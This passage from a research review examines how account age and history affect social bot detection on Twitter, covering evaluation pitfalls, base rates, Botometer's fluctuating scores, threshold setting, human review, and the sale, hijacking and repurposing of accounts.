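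The ratings in the paper's text don't fully match those in its table. The text describes 24 features, with 16 rated low and four medium, but the table lists 25, with 15 rated low and six medium. The text also describes the ratio of accounts followed to followers as easy to evade, but its rating in the table is medium.

A more basic problem with the high rating for account age is that a bot gets older just by surviving, even though nobody can change its creation date. The researchers note that a spammer could obtain an existing old account, which they judged expensive, but they give less weight to the possibility that the spammer already has one. Many of the Turkish trend bots and purchased retweet bots were already more than a year old when their operators put them to use.

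Account age can be a useful feature where most bots are new. In the data from Yang, Harkreader and Gu, it tied for first among 18 features on one measure of usefulness and ranked seventh and eighth on the other two. But although account age is hard to tamper with, it can still lead a classifier to mislabel a long-lived bot.

Two of their other features are also likely to change with age. The following rate divides the number of accounts followed by account age, so recent follows affect it less as the account gets older, as with BotometerLite's rates. The clustering coefficient depends on links that may have existed for years. If somebody takes over an ordinary user's account, the old links may keep it looking normal for some time.

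### Spam accounts with long posting histories

*If It Looks Like a Spammer and Behaves Like a Spammer* (Almaatouq, Shmueli and colleagues, 2016) offers more direct evidence on how an account's history affects detection. The researchers collected 114 million tweets from 30 million accounts in March and early April 2013. Twitter later suspended or removed over 7% of the accounts. The researchers treated these as spammers and used a statistical model to split them into two groups by behaviour.

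Half of the accounts in the first group had posted fewer than 29 tweets. The median in the second group was about 2,000, similar to that of legitimate users. The default profile settings remained on 76% of accounts in the first group, compared with 36% in the second and 22% of legitimate accounts. The researchers suspect that most accounts in the second group belonged to real people before spammers took them over.

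Classifiers distinguished the first group from legitimate users better than they did the second. Almaatouq and colleagues also measured each feature's information gain, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about whether an account is a spammer.

| Feature | First group (few posts) | Second group (many posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of mentions made and received | 0.075 | 0.056 |
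| Number of followers | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| Total posts | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Posts liked | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Links per post | 0.020 | 0.014 |

All five features were less informative for the second group. The drop was largest for the number of posts liked, at 37%, and was about a quarter for the features based on mentions and followers. This fits the idea that a long history weakens some profile totals more than it weakens signs of how an account interacts with others.

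Part of the drop in information gain could reflect the sizes of the two groups, because information gain also falls when a group is rarer. The model also separated the groups partly by their number of tweets, so the second group's resemblance to legitimate users on that feature was partly a result of the grouping. The researchers did not compare the accounts by age, and a high number of tweets does not show that an account is old, since an account can make 2,000 posts in a few weeks.

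Lin and Huang (2013), in *A Study of Effective Features for Detecting Long-surviving Twitter Spam Accounts*, studied spam accounts that had survived Twitter's own checks. They collected 26,758 accounts and about 508,000 tweets between September 2011 and March 2012, then tracked 816 long-surviving spam accounts and recorded their lifespans.

They found that some common features did little to identify these accounts and kept only two: the URL rate (how often an account posts links) and the interaction rate (how much it interacts with other users). A decision tree using these two features had an estimated precision of 82.9% to 88.5% and a recall of 98.7% to 99.9%.

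This is strong evidence that a long life does not always make an account hard to detect. The two features describe what an account posts and how it deals with others, so there is no reason to expect age alone to weaken them. The collection averaged only 19 tweets per account, which suggests that a detector could find these spammers without many tweets from each.

The near-perfect recall applies only to long-surviving accounts that the researchers had already identified as spam. If links helped them identify those accounts, a classifier based on links would naturally find them again. It could miss a political bot that rarely posts links. About 12% to 17% of the flagged accounts were false alarms, and that share would rise in a population with fewer spammers.

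### Timing within a session

Another way to avoid dilution is to study short periods of activity. Pozzana and Ferrara (2018), in *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics*, divided accounts' timelines into sessions, starting a new one after at least 60 minutes of inactivity. Their data covered the two weeks before the second round of the 2017 French presidential election. They used Botometer to label about 19,000 accounts as bots and 290,000 as human.

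Over sessions of 20 to 25 posts, people's share of retweets and replies rose, they mentioned more users, and their own posts became shorter. Bots showed no clear trend in any of these. The researchers suggest that people, unlike software, become tired and more drawn into conversation as a session continues. They labelled the accounts using Botometer, which had no session features, so the difference does not come directly from the labelling. However, any bots that Botometer missed would be absent from the bot group.

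Pozzana and Ferrara then trained classifiers on a separate collection of 5,000 bots and 3,500 people. Six features, such as length and number of links, described each tweet. Three more gave the tweet's session identifier, its position in the session, and the session's length. With all nine features, the best versions of three classifiers reached an AUC of 97%, compared with 83% without the session features.

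Those figures overstate how well the method would work on new accounts because the researchers tested the classifiers on a full dataset that included the tweets used to train them. In cross-validation, the average AUC with all nine features was between 81% and 86%, but the paper gives no equivalent averages without the session features. The session identifier may also have caused the classifiers to overfit to particular training sessions. For a fourth type of classifier, the session features raised the AUC on the full dataset by only four points, from 80% to 84%.

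Session features could still suit long-lived accounts. A session lasts a few hours whatever the account's age, and an older account may have hundreds of sessions to compare. But measuring a trend within a session requires several posts close together, and a bot that posts once a day has only one post per session. Many of the purchased retweet bots would also produce short sessions, because they typically waited about an hour between retweets.

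The gaps between posts may still help identify slower bots. Pozzana and Ferrara found that gaps of exactly 10, 15 or 30 minutes were more common than neighbouring values, especially among bots. A longer history gives a detector more gaps to count, which makes a regular schedule easier to distinguish from chance.

### Why classifiers misjudge particular accounts

In *Why a bot is undetectable?*, Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues (2024) examined individual errors on TwiBot-20. They trained a random forest on profile features, including account age and the five lifetime rates from BotometerLite, and on averages from tweets, such as the number of links and hashtags. The classifier missed 50 of 640 bots (92% recall) and wrongly flagged 165 of 543 people (a 30% false positive rate). The paper's text describes missed bots as the more common error, but its figures show more false positives.

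For each of the 215 errors, the researchers calculated how much every feature had pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer. They then grouped errors with similar causes and found five groups, which covered 86% of the errors.

In one group, the average number of links strongly influenced the result. Two typical accounts from this group, a bot and a person, had only two and three tweets, so a single link could change the average a lot. Another group included a bot that covered sports events mostly in plain text without links. Two groups contained only people, including a journalist and activist who used many mentions and hashtags.

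Lopez-Joya and colleagues recommend requiring a minimum number of posts before a detector relies on an account's averages. A bot that has posted for years would usually meet that minimum, which avoids errors from having too few posts. More posts would not help identify the sports bot, however, because its usual behaviour lacked the signs that the classifier had learned to associate with bots.

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) provides stronger evidence that an account's history can help a detector. On 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, a classifier that used only account-history features had an AUC of 97.7%. Adding features from post content raised it to 98.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rewriting the bots' tweets to look more human weakened the text-based classifiers but had almost no effect on the history-based one.

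A single AUC for all 2,432 accounts cannot show whether the classifier did worse on older bots than on newer ones. Creation dates may also have revealed some bots, as they did in the decoy data, if the benchmark used different methods to collect bot and human accounts.

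## Testing a detector on old accounts and setting its threshold

A detector can have high overall recall and still miss most long-lived bots. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the 900 short-lived bots in a test set and 45% of the 100 long-lived ones. It catches 855 short-lived bots and 45 long-lived bots, or 900 of the 1,000, so its overall recall is 90%.

The 90% detection rate holds only for that mix of bots, and a live platform may have a very different mix because long-lived bots accumulate. If nine short-lived bots keep registering for every long-lived one, and short-lived bots last 10 days while long-lived ones last 500, about 85% of the bots online on any given day will be long-lived. The same detector would catch only about 53% of all the bots online that day.

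Reporting recall separately for each age group would show whether a detector misses more of the older bots. The groups should use an account's age on the day of scoring, because nobody yet knows how long the account will last. Each group also needs enough bots for a precise estimate. If the oldest group has 100 bots, a measured recall of 45% is consistent with a true value from about 35% to 55%.

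*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) reports results for influence campaigns in a similar format. It sets each detector's threshold so that the detector flags 10% of genuine accounts kept out of training, then gives recall for each campaign. Researchers could give recall for each age group in the same way, provided they also report the false positive rate for genuine accounts of each age.

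### Why random splits flatter a detector

Most studies shuffle their labelled accounts and hold back a random share for testing. But the bots in a botnet often follow the same template, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. If a botnet has 1,000 accounts and 300 go into the test set, the classifier has trained on 700 accounts much like them. It can score almost perfectly by learning patterns specific to that botnet, yet fail to detect any of the accounts in the next one.

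One stricter test leaves a whole botnet out of the training data. Another trains the classifier on earlier accounts and tests it on later ones. This second test avoids what *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls "temporal bias", where some of the training data is newer than the test data. The same time order has to apply to features as well as accounts, because a profile downloaded in 2023 contains information that no detector could have had in 2020.

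Detectors for malware-generated web domains, a related problem, lose accuracy quickly in such tests. *DRIFT* (2026) trained classifiers on one year's data and tested them on later years. They missed far more of these domains as the gap grew, and even classifiers trained on 2023 data became much worse within a year or two. Social bots may change more slowly, and the yearly figures for promotional bots were too few to show how much those bots changed.

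A time split tests for drift, but it doesn't show how well a detector works on old accounts, since many accounts in the later period may be new. Following one group of bots as they age doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the date changes too. To begin to separate the effects of age and date, researchers would need to score bots from several registration years at several ages each.

The choice of genuine accounts also affects the test result. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on genuine users who post as often as bots do. For long-lived bots, the genuine accounts should also be as old as the bots. Otherwise, a classifier may do well or badly just because it has learned to tell old accounts from new ones.

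### Three groups of bots that Twitter left in place

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known comparison of older and newer bots. It covers three groups of "social spambots", which mixed promotion with harmless posts. A marketing firm ran the first group, nearly 1,000 accounts, for a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. These bots used stolen photos and invented biographies, and had thousands of followers. They posted a few tweets a day, mostly quotations and songs, but retweeted each of the candidate's posts within minutes. The second group promoted Talnts, an app for hiring artists, and the third advertised products on Amazon.

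The researchers confirmed by hand that these accounts were bots by comparing them with one another to find shared behaviour. They also collected four groups of traditional spambots, 3,351 fake followers bought from three sellers, and 3,474 genuine accounts whose owners had answered a question. They later checked what had happened to most of these groups.

| Group | Average year of registration | Accounts | Suspended | Still on Twitter |
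|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social spambots: election | 2012 | 994 | 5% | 95% |
| Social spambots: Talnts | 2014 | 3,457 | 4% | 96% |
| Social spambots: Amazon | 2011 | 467 | 0% | over 99% |
| Traditional spambots: malicious links | 2009 | 1,000 | 9% | 89% |
| Traditional spambots: scam links | 2014 | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| Fake followers | 2012 | 3,351 | 73% | 25% |
| Genuine accounts | 2011 | 3,474 | under 1% | 97% |

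The groups differ in design, and survival is one of the outcomes the study measures. The "newer" bots were not always newer accounts, since the Amazon group registered about three years before the scam-link group.

The difference in suspension rates between old and new designs is much smaller when fake followers are excluded. With all groups pooled, the rate is 59% for the older designs and 4% for the social spambots, close to the figures in Cresci's later review. But three-quarters of the accounts with older designs are fake followers. Without them, the rate for older designs is 17%, and most of the 2009 spammers were still on Twitter.

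Cresci and colleagues conclude that suspension depended on a bot's design and behaviour, not its age. Their main evidence is that Twitter suspended nearly all the scam-link bots, which were younger than most of the social spambots. This shows that design can matter more than age, but age might still matter among bots of the same design.

They then recruited 247 Twitter users through a crowdsourcing site to judge 4,428 accounts one at a time. At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided. The judges recognised 1,385 of 1,516 traditional spambots (91%) but only 328 of 1,393 social spambots (24%). They also mistook 8% of the genuine accounts for bots.

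The recruitment rules probably widened the gap. To count as reliable, judges had to answer more than 70% of the test questions correctly. Those questions included traditional spambots but no social ones, so people who were poor at spotting traditional spambots were more likely to fail. Even so, people chosen for their skill with older bots had a recall of 24%, which suggests that the newer designs were hard to recognise one at a time.

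Finally, the researchers tested detectors on two sets of accounts, one built around the election bots and one around the Amazon bots. The table gives the detectors' recall, with Twitter's suspensions for comparison.

| | Election bots | Amazon bots |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's suspensions | 5% | 0% |
| Human judges | 8% | 51% |
| Classifier by Yang, Harkreader and Gu | 17% | 41% |
| BotOrNot, an early Botometer | 21% | 95% |
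| Clustering by 126 features, mostly from text | 36% | 31% |
| Two methods that compare accounts for similar behaviour | 94% and 97% | 94% and 86% |

Twitter had suspended none of the Amazon bots, yet BotOrNot found 95% of them, so their survival is poor evidence that they were hard to detect. The published figures for that test contain an error. Accuracy must lie between the recall (95%) and the share of genuine accounts correctly passed (98%), but it is given as 92%. The human judges also found the Amazon bots much easier to identify than the election bots, which suggests that they were relatively easy to detect.

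BotOrNot's failure on the election bots may reflect its training on young, decoy-caught spammers as much as the bots' disguise.

### Leaving out a whole botnet

*LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018) showed that training a detector on unsuitable examples can make almost any bot hard to detect. The researchers assembled about 1.5 million bots in more than 20 classes, most of which were single botnets or collections from earlier studies. They described each account with 30 features, including the number of days between its registration and its latest tweet.

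The main test used 500 bots from each of the larger classes and as many genuine accounts as bots. With a random split, the best classifier reached about 94% accuracy. One class was then removed from the training data and the classifier was tested on that class, a procedure repeated 100 times for each class. Average recall on the missing class was 57.5%.

In a separate run, the researchers added a few bots from the missing class back to the training data. The last column below shows recall with 32 of these bots added back.

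| Class left out | Recall with no examples | Recall with 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bursty Bots | 98% | 99% |
| Fake followers | 87% | 88% |
| Bots caught with decoys | 78% | 81% |
| Star Wars bots | 62% | over 99% |
| Social spambots, second group | 1% | 95% |
| Traditional spambots, first group | 2% | 49% |
| Traditional spambots, fourth group | 2% | 97% |

The Bursty Bots posted a few links immediately after registering and then stopped posting. The classifier detected nearly all of them without having been trained on any, which fits the idea that bots with a short active life are easier to recognise. But it also detected most of the fake followers, which had survived for years.

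The classifier missed spambots of both old and new designs. It seems more likely to have missed them because they were unfamiliar than because they were sophisticated, especially since 32 examples were enough to raise recall from almost nothing to at least 95% in two of the three groups. If long-lived bots behave similarly, a few dozen labelled examples from each botnet could help a great deal, though someone would still have to find them. The test left out genuine accounts, so it does not show whether the extra examples raised the false positive rate.

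Echeverría and colleagues also checked samples of the bots on Botometer, with almost the reverse results. Only 3% of the Bursty Bots scored above 0.5 on Botometer's 0-to-1 scale, compared with more than 92% of each group of social spambots. In the earlier test by Cresci and colleagues, BotOrNot found only 21% of the election bots.

The social spambots were older in the second study, so if age made them harder to detect, another factor outweighed that effect. Botometer's developers may have added these bots, or similar ones, to its training data. The two studies may also have used different thresholds, and the later one was limited to bots that were still on Twitter.

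### Benchmarks that a single question can solve

A random split is especially misleading when the dataset is easy. Hays and colleagues could classify the 2017 dataset from Cresci and colleagues almost perfectly with a single yes-or-no question. BotOrNot had missed four-fifths of the election bots in that dataset, so a near-perfect score from a classifier trained on it is weak evidence that the classifier would find unfamiliar bots.

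Combining collections of the same type of bot may not solve this problem. Hays and colleagues could identify with 97% accuracy which of seven collections a spam bot came from, using at most four questions per account. Bots labeled "spam" may therefore have little else in common.

They recommend testing simple rules alongside complex detectors. For long-lived bots, a rule based only on account age would be a useful check. If it did nearly as well as the full detector, much of the detector's score would come from the age difference between the bots and the genuine accounts.

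### Newer detectors tested on unfamiliar data

Many recent detectors use graph neural networks, which combine an account's own features with those of the accounts it is connected to. Some studies still test these detectors on the standard splits of a dataset, as *BotUmc* (2025) does with three Twitter datasets. This makes a detector easy to compare with earlier ones but doesn't test it on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

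In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, training their detector on 13 datasets and testing it on two later ones, TwiBot-20 and a 2023 collection of bots that used language models. They used a language model to summarise each account's posts, then trained a smaller one to judge the account from its profile and the summary. A further training step discourages the detector from relying on clues that reveal which dataset an account came from.

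| Detector | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on the 2023 bots |
|---|---|---|
| Five graph detectors | 56–70% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-nano, given instructions only | 48% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, given instructions only | 57% | 80% |
| Detector by Qiao and colleagues | 80% | 96% |

The comparison favours the researchers' own method because the graph detectors had trained on only one dataset, from 2015. The graph detectors' results also varied widely between runs. About 56% of the accounts in TwiBot-20 are bots, so DeepSeek-V3.2 did hardly better there than if it had called every account a bot. Neither language model had trained on labelled accounts for this task, and stronger models might do better.

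The best result on TwiBot-20 is below the 82% achieved by checking only whether an account has a verification badge. However, that rule was chosen using the dataset's own labels, which gives it an advantage over a detector that has never seen them.

The accuracy of language-model detectors can also vary greatly between collections. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that one such detector, LMBot, was 90% accurate on the 2023 bots and 49% accurate on BotSim-24, another collection of bots driven by language models.

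Qiao and colleagues do not report results by account age, and neither does *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, which examines subgroups by number of posts instead. Yet age was among the features that best separated that study's bots from its human accounts. On the study's reference date, the bots averaged 1,429 days old and the human accounts 2,420 days.

The bots in that study were therefore nearly four years old on average, and the classifier still had an AUC of 97.7%. This may not mean that old bots are easy to detect, because 46% of the human accounts had a verification badge, compared with 1% of the bots. The classifier may largely have been separating bots from well-known people. According to the study, bots that patiently build up a normal-looking history would defeat features based on account age.

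### What happens when bots are rare

Most test sets contain a far higher share of bots than a platform does. Suppose a detector has 85% recall and a 15% false positive rate. On 10,000 accounts of which 100 are bots, it flags 85 bots and 1,485 genuine accounts, so its precision is 85 out of 1,570, or about 5%.

In general, where b is the share of accounts that are bots:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

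| Share of accounts that are bots | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% |

Recall, the false positive rate and the AUC are the same in every row, so a detector can have a high AUC and very low precision.

The share of bots may also vary with account age, so researchers have to estimate precision separately for old accounts. Suppose Alfifi and Caverlee's classifier caught 85% of the long-lived suspended accounts in their full Arabic data and wrongly flagged 15% of all the others. Because long-lived suspended accounts are rare in that data, they would make up fewer than one in 200 of the accounts flagged.

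If 1% of accounts are bots, a detector with 85% recall needs a false positive rate below 0.9% to reach even 50% precision. To be 95% confident that the rate for old accounts is that low, a researcher would have to test about 350 old genuine accounts without a single error.

### Scores that change from day to day

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer, a widely used detector, under more realistic conditions. They ran version 3 daily for three months in 2019 on 4,134 accounts. These should have been easy to classify, because the human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots.

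Botometer's AUC was 85%. The researchers resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, to match an estimate for Twitter as a whole, and applied a threshold of 0.76 from an earlier study. Precision was 59% and recall was 20%. When they used only German politicians as the human accounts, with mostly English-language bots, precision fell to 24% and recall to 10%.

Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.4% for the full set of accounts. If bots made up 1% of accounts instead of 15%, precision would fall from 59% to about 8%.

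The researchers checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged as bots. One had set up automatic posting from Facebook to Twitter. Most of the others were largely inactive and had not tweeted during the study. Genuine accounts that have become inactive may therefore be at particular risk of being wrongly flagged, and many old accounts have become inactive.

Some accounts also moved back and forth across the threshold. The table gives the share that had at least one daily score above 0.76 and at least one below it.

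| Accounts | Crossed the threshold |
|---|---|
| Self-declared and other obvious bots | 27.2% |
| German-language bots | 22.2% |
| Bots from Botometer's own training data | 13.9% |
| German politicians | 7.4% |
| People from Botometer's own training data | 3.1% |
| US politicians | 0.6% |

A study that scored these bots on a single day could have missed some that it would have flagged a week later. But flagging an account whenever any daily score exceeds the threshold would create more false positives, because each new score is another chance for an error, so averaging several scores is safer. The researchers recommend checking how results change over time. They note that version 4 of Botometer performed better overall but might still be vulnerable to such changes.

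Scoring an account again is most useful when its first score was close to the threshold and it has posted since. If an account posts once a day, a second Botometer score a week later would use 193 of the 200 posts used for the first, so getting a similar score would add little evidence.

### Setting the threshold for an old account

The threshold should depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an account is a bot, F the cost of removing a genuine account, and M the cost of leaving a bot in place. Removing the account has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it has an expected cost of p × M. Removal is the better choice when:

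p > F / (F + M)

If wrongly removing a genuine account is four times as bad as leaving a bot up, the platform should remove an account only when p, the probability that it is a bot, is above 80%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%.

Suspending a genuine account usually does more harm if the account is old, because its owner can lose years of posts, contacts and followers, and other people lose access to those posts. That is a reason to require stronger evidence before removing an old account. But an old bot may also have more followers than a new one and do more harm if it stays, so both F and M can rise with age.

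The formula works only if the detector's output is a true probability. About 80% of the accounts it rates 80% likely to be bots must actually be bots, and this must hold among old accounts as well as new ones. Calibrating the detector on a test set that is half bots would make its probabilities far too high for a platform where bots are rare.

A single threshold can also wrongly flag a larger share of genuine accounts in one age group than in another. It might flag 1% of new genuine accounts and 5% of old ones, while the overall rate looks acceptable. Platforms can avoid this by setting a threshold for each age group, using genuine accounts of that age. If recall among old bots is then very low, the detector needs better features or training data, because lowering the threshold would flag more genuine users.

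### Human review and appeals

When the evidence falls short of the threshold for removal, a platform can ask a person to review the account. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise researchers who want to report the number of bots to check every flagged account by hand, or a random sample if there are too many to check. They also recommend checking some of the accounts the detector did not flag, which is the only way to learn what it misses.

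Review helps only if the reviewers can recognise the bots. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 85 of the 100 bots and 1,485 genuine accounts. Suppose the reviewers performed like the crowdsourced judges, who recognised 24% of social spambots and mistook 8% of genuine users for bots. If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, they would label about 20 of the flagged bots and 119 of the flagged genuine accounts as bots. Precision would rise from 5% to 14%, but the combined process would catch only about 20 of the 100 bots.

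Practice alone may not improve these results. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), participants reported suspected bots for five days and showed no measurable learning. Reviewers may do better if they can compare suspicious accounts with one another, as Cresci and colleagues did when labelling their social spambots.

Human review is also important when accounts differ from those a detector was trained on. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends it for such cases, and warns about detectors that are retrained on their own classifications. If a detector wrongly flags a group of genuine users and is then retrained on those flags, it may become more likely to flag similar users.

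Owners should be able to appeal any removal, but appeals matter most for old accounts because wrongly removing one can do the most harm. The platform should keep the account's posts and followers while an appeal is possible, so that it can restore the account. It can also record successful appeals by account age to count confirmed false positives. That count will be too low, since the owner of a rarely used account may not notice the removal for months.

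## Reading an account's history for sale, takeover and change of use

An account's creation date shows when somebody registered it, but not who has run it since. An account from 2012 may have sat unused until 2019, or its owner may have sold it. Somebody may also have hijacked it from a genuine user, or changed its name and purpose while keeping its followers.

| History | Trace it can leave |
|---|---|
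| Dormant, then active | a long gap before the first posts, or between old posts and new ones |
| Sold | a sudden change of language, subject or location; many accounts that start posting at the same time |
| Hijacked | posts that clash with the owner's usual ones, then deletions or a complaint from the owner |
| Renamed for a new purpose | a new name and description, missing old posts, and followers who joined for something else |

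One account can have several of these histories. A seller may register it, leave it dormant for a year, and then sell it to a buyer who renames it. None of the traces shows that software runs the account, because people also buy and hijack accounts to use by hand.

### The market in ready-made accounts

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over about ten months, with Twitter's permission. They also noted what merchants charged for accounts on other sites, but did not buy any and warn that some of the offers may have been scams.

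| Type of account | Price each |
|---|---|
| Twitter, all types | 1 to 20 cents (median 4 cents) |
| Twitter, email address not confirmed | 3.0 cents on average |
| Twitter, email address confirmed | 4.7 cents on average |
| Facebook, no phone number confirmed | 10 cents |
| Facebook, phone number confirmed | 45 cents to $1.50 |
| Google, phone number confirmed | 3 to 50 cents |

Some merchants advertised "pre-aged" accounts, which were months old and already had biographies. The study doesn't list prices by age, but age seems to have added little to the price. One merchant's accounts had a median age of 323 days and cost 4 cents each, while another sold accounts less than a day old for 1 to 3 cents. Yang, Harkreader and Gu had argued that account age was a dependable feature, partly because they judged old accounts expensive to obtain. These prices weaken that argument, at least for accounts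 under a year old with no real following.

Buyers had a reason to want older accounts. According to Thomas and colleagues, two of whom worked at Twitter, the company disabled new accounts on weak early signs of misbehaviour but required much stronger evidence against older ones, to avoid harming genuine users. Some older bots may survive because the platform requires more evidence to remove them, even if they are no better disguised.

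Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant. It checked mainly for spam and aggressive following, and dormant accounts do neither. The researchers therefore built a classifier that used patterns in how the merchants' software named accounts and completed the sign-up form. It recognised 95% of the accounts they had bought.

They applied it to about a year of registrations and flagged several million accounts. Twitter suspended those it had not already removed. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts appealed, and Twitter judged 93% of those appeals to be fraudulent. The researchers estimated the precision at over 99.99%, but this assumes that every wrongly suspended owner appealed.

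The team then placed new orders with ten merchants. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the 14,067 accounts that arrived. Two weeks later, the team received another 6,879 accounts, of which 54% were suspended, so the merchants were already replacing their stock. The researchers recommended running such checks at registration, which would catch accounts before sellers could let them age.

Elmas found signs of similar stockpiling among the Turkish trend bots. Of the bots that registered in 2020 and were still on Twitter in 2023, 84% first attacked in 2021 or later. New bots also tended to appear around the time of Twitter's purges. The 84% may be somewhat too high, because bots that began attacking earlier had more time to be caught and removed before the 2023 count.

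### Hijacked accounts

A hijacked account comes with a real person's posts and contacts. To measure how often accounts are hijacked, Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Consequences of Connectivity*, collected 8.7 billion tweets with links, posted by 168 million users between January and October 2013. They grouped tweets that shared a link or had nearly the same wording, then merged groups with many users in common. This produced 16,206 clusters, each with at least 2,000 users.

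A cluster could be a harmless meme, spam from hijacked accounts, or spam from accounts created to send it. To tell these apart, the researchers waited a month after the collection ended and checked 1,000 tweets and 1,000 users from each cluster. Many deleted tweets pointed to hijacking, because victims tend to delete the spam and keep their accounts. Many suspended users pointed to fraudulent accounts, because Twitter suspends accounts made for spamming. A classifier based mainly on these two signs was 99.4% accurate on clusters they had labelled by hand.

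It identified about 14 million hijacked accounts, or 8% of the users in the data, and nearly 5 million fraudulent ones. The median hijacking lasted one day. After Twitter took back control of the accounts, 21% of victims never returned. A genuine account can therefore stop posting after a hijacking, and a reviewer might mistake the gap for a sign that a seller was stockpiling accounts.

The method finds only large campaigns that post links. An earlier system, COMPA, can examine individual accounts by checking whether a new message fits the account's usual language, apps and posting frequency. Thomas and colleagues object that people's habits also change when they travel or install a new app, and that keeping a history for every account takes a lot of resources.

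Some hijackers share an account with its owner for months. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) identified 108,682 accounts that had promoted fake Turkish trends from 2015 to 2019. The researchers examined 1,031 that were still active in March 2019. Of these, 304 looked inactive and 157 only retweeted, but 486 had recent, original posts and conversations with other users. The researchers suspect that most of the 486 were hijacked accounts belonging to real people.

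They contacted 13 of the apparent victims, eight through Twitter and five through Instagram or Facebook, and confirmed that attackers had partial control of their accounts. Some victims had not known about the hijacking, while others felt helpless or thought the problem too minor to deal with. The researchers also let the attackers take over a decoy account, which the attackers used to post and delete 563 tweets in six months. These hijackings probably lasted much longer than the one-day median because the attackers deleted their posts before the owners noticed them.

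An old creation date does not show whether an account was sold, taken over or put to a new use. In one group of 2,079 trend bots, 62% were created between 2012 and 2014, but the group joined no attacks until January 2019. Elmas and colleagues think someone may have bought or hijacked the accounts in bulk.

### A new identity with the old followers

One Turkish account posted romantic quotations under the name and picture of an attractive woman until it had 40,000 followers. Somebody then bought it on an underground forum, deleted the old posts, and renamed it to attack a civic group during the 2015 elections. It still had 34,000 followers in September 2022.

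*Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) defines misleading repurposing as giving an account a new identity or purpose while misleading the public about its history. The researchers searched for it in the Internet Archive's collection of 1% of all tweets. Each tweet comes with a copy of its author's profile at the time, so they could compare an account's profile before and after a change of username.

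Username changes were too common to be suspicious on their own. About 59 million of the 446 million accounts in the collection, or 13%, had changed usernames at least once. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to look for changes that left little connection between the old profile and the new one. They ran it on 1.57 million active accounts with at least 5,000 followers, and it flagged 106,548 as possibly repurposed. By May 2022, Twitter had suspended 21% of those.

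The total is a rough estimate, because even experts often could not tell whether an account had been repurposed. Two of the researchers reviewed 1,000 accounts that an early version of the classifier flagged. They agreed that 562 were repurposed and 127 were not, but were unsure or disagreed about the other 311. Later versions were more accurate, but the researchers still advise having an expert check each flagged account.

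Repurposed accounts were much more likely to have lost old posts. The tweet count fell in 32% of 1,595 repurposings, compared with 5% of 1,385 other username changes. More of the repurposed accounts had also used hashtags to promise that they would follow back anyone who followed them. Long dormancy was a less consistent sign, common before a repurposing among accounts that Twitter had linked to state operations but not among popular accounts in general.

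### Posts that vanish before anyone looks

A detector such as Botometer downloads only the posts that remain on an account. The Turkish trend bots usually deleted theirs within ten minutes. In 71% of 1,650 fake trends from the summer of 2019, the bots had deleted all the attack posts in the 1% sample before the slogan appeared on the trending list.

Elmas later examined the trend bots that were still on Twitter. About 9% had no posts on their profiles, and 87% appeared to have stopped posting at least a month before their last known attack. For these accounts, a detector would have had no posts or only old ones to analyse. If the owner of a hijacked account still used it, a detector might analyse 200 genuine posts and score the account as human. A longer history can't correct that score if it leaves out everything the bot did.

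Missing posts can also mislead people who study a trend afterwards. According to Elmas, bots started a Turkish hashtag calling for Syrians to leave and then deleted their posts, so at least five studies attributed the hashtag to genuine users.

*Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues, 2022) used a much fuller record, a stream of deletion notices that Twitter sold to business customers so they could delete their own copies of the tweets. Over 30 days in spring 2021, the study counted about 1.2 billion deletions by 11.6 million accounts, leaving out any account on days when it deleted fewer than ten tweets.

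Most of this bulk deletion was probably ordinary tidying, since 68% of the accounts did it on only one day. But 27,065 accounts deleted tweets in bulk every day, and accounts that deleted on more days tended to have higher bot scores. Half of the one-day deleters removed posts with a median age of over a year, which would fit a privacy clean-up. The corresponding figure for daily deleters was 39 days.

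The researchers also found 1,715 accounts that seemed to exceed Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day and delete many of those posts. Twitter had suspended only 13 of these accounts by September 2021. Some may have had permission to exceed the limit, as Amazon's customer-service account apparently did, and others may have been included by mistake because Twitter supplied outdated post counts. The 120 accounts that exceeded the limit on more than one day are stronger evidence of abuse. Another 1,884 accounts belonged to networks that repeatedly liked and unliked posts that their authors later deleted, and Twitter had suspended 20% of these accounts.

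### What archived snapshots add

Outsiders who don't receive deletion notices can look for deletions by comparing copies of a profile from different dates. If an account has 1,000 posts on Monday and 950 on Tuesday, it must have deleted at least 50. If it also published 200 new posts in between, it deleted 250. But if it published 200 and deleted 200, the total would stay the same and the comparison would miss the deletions.

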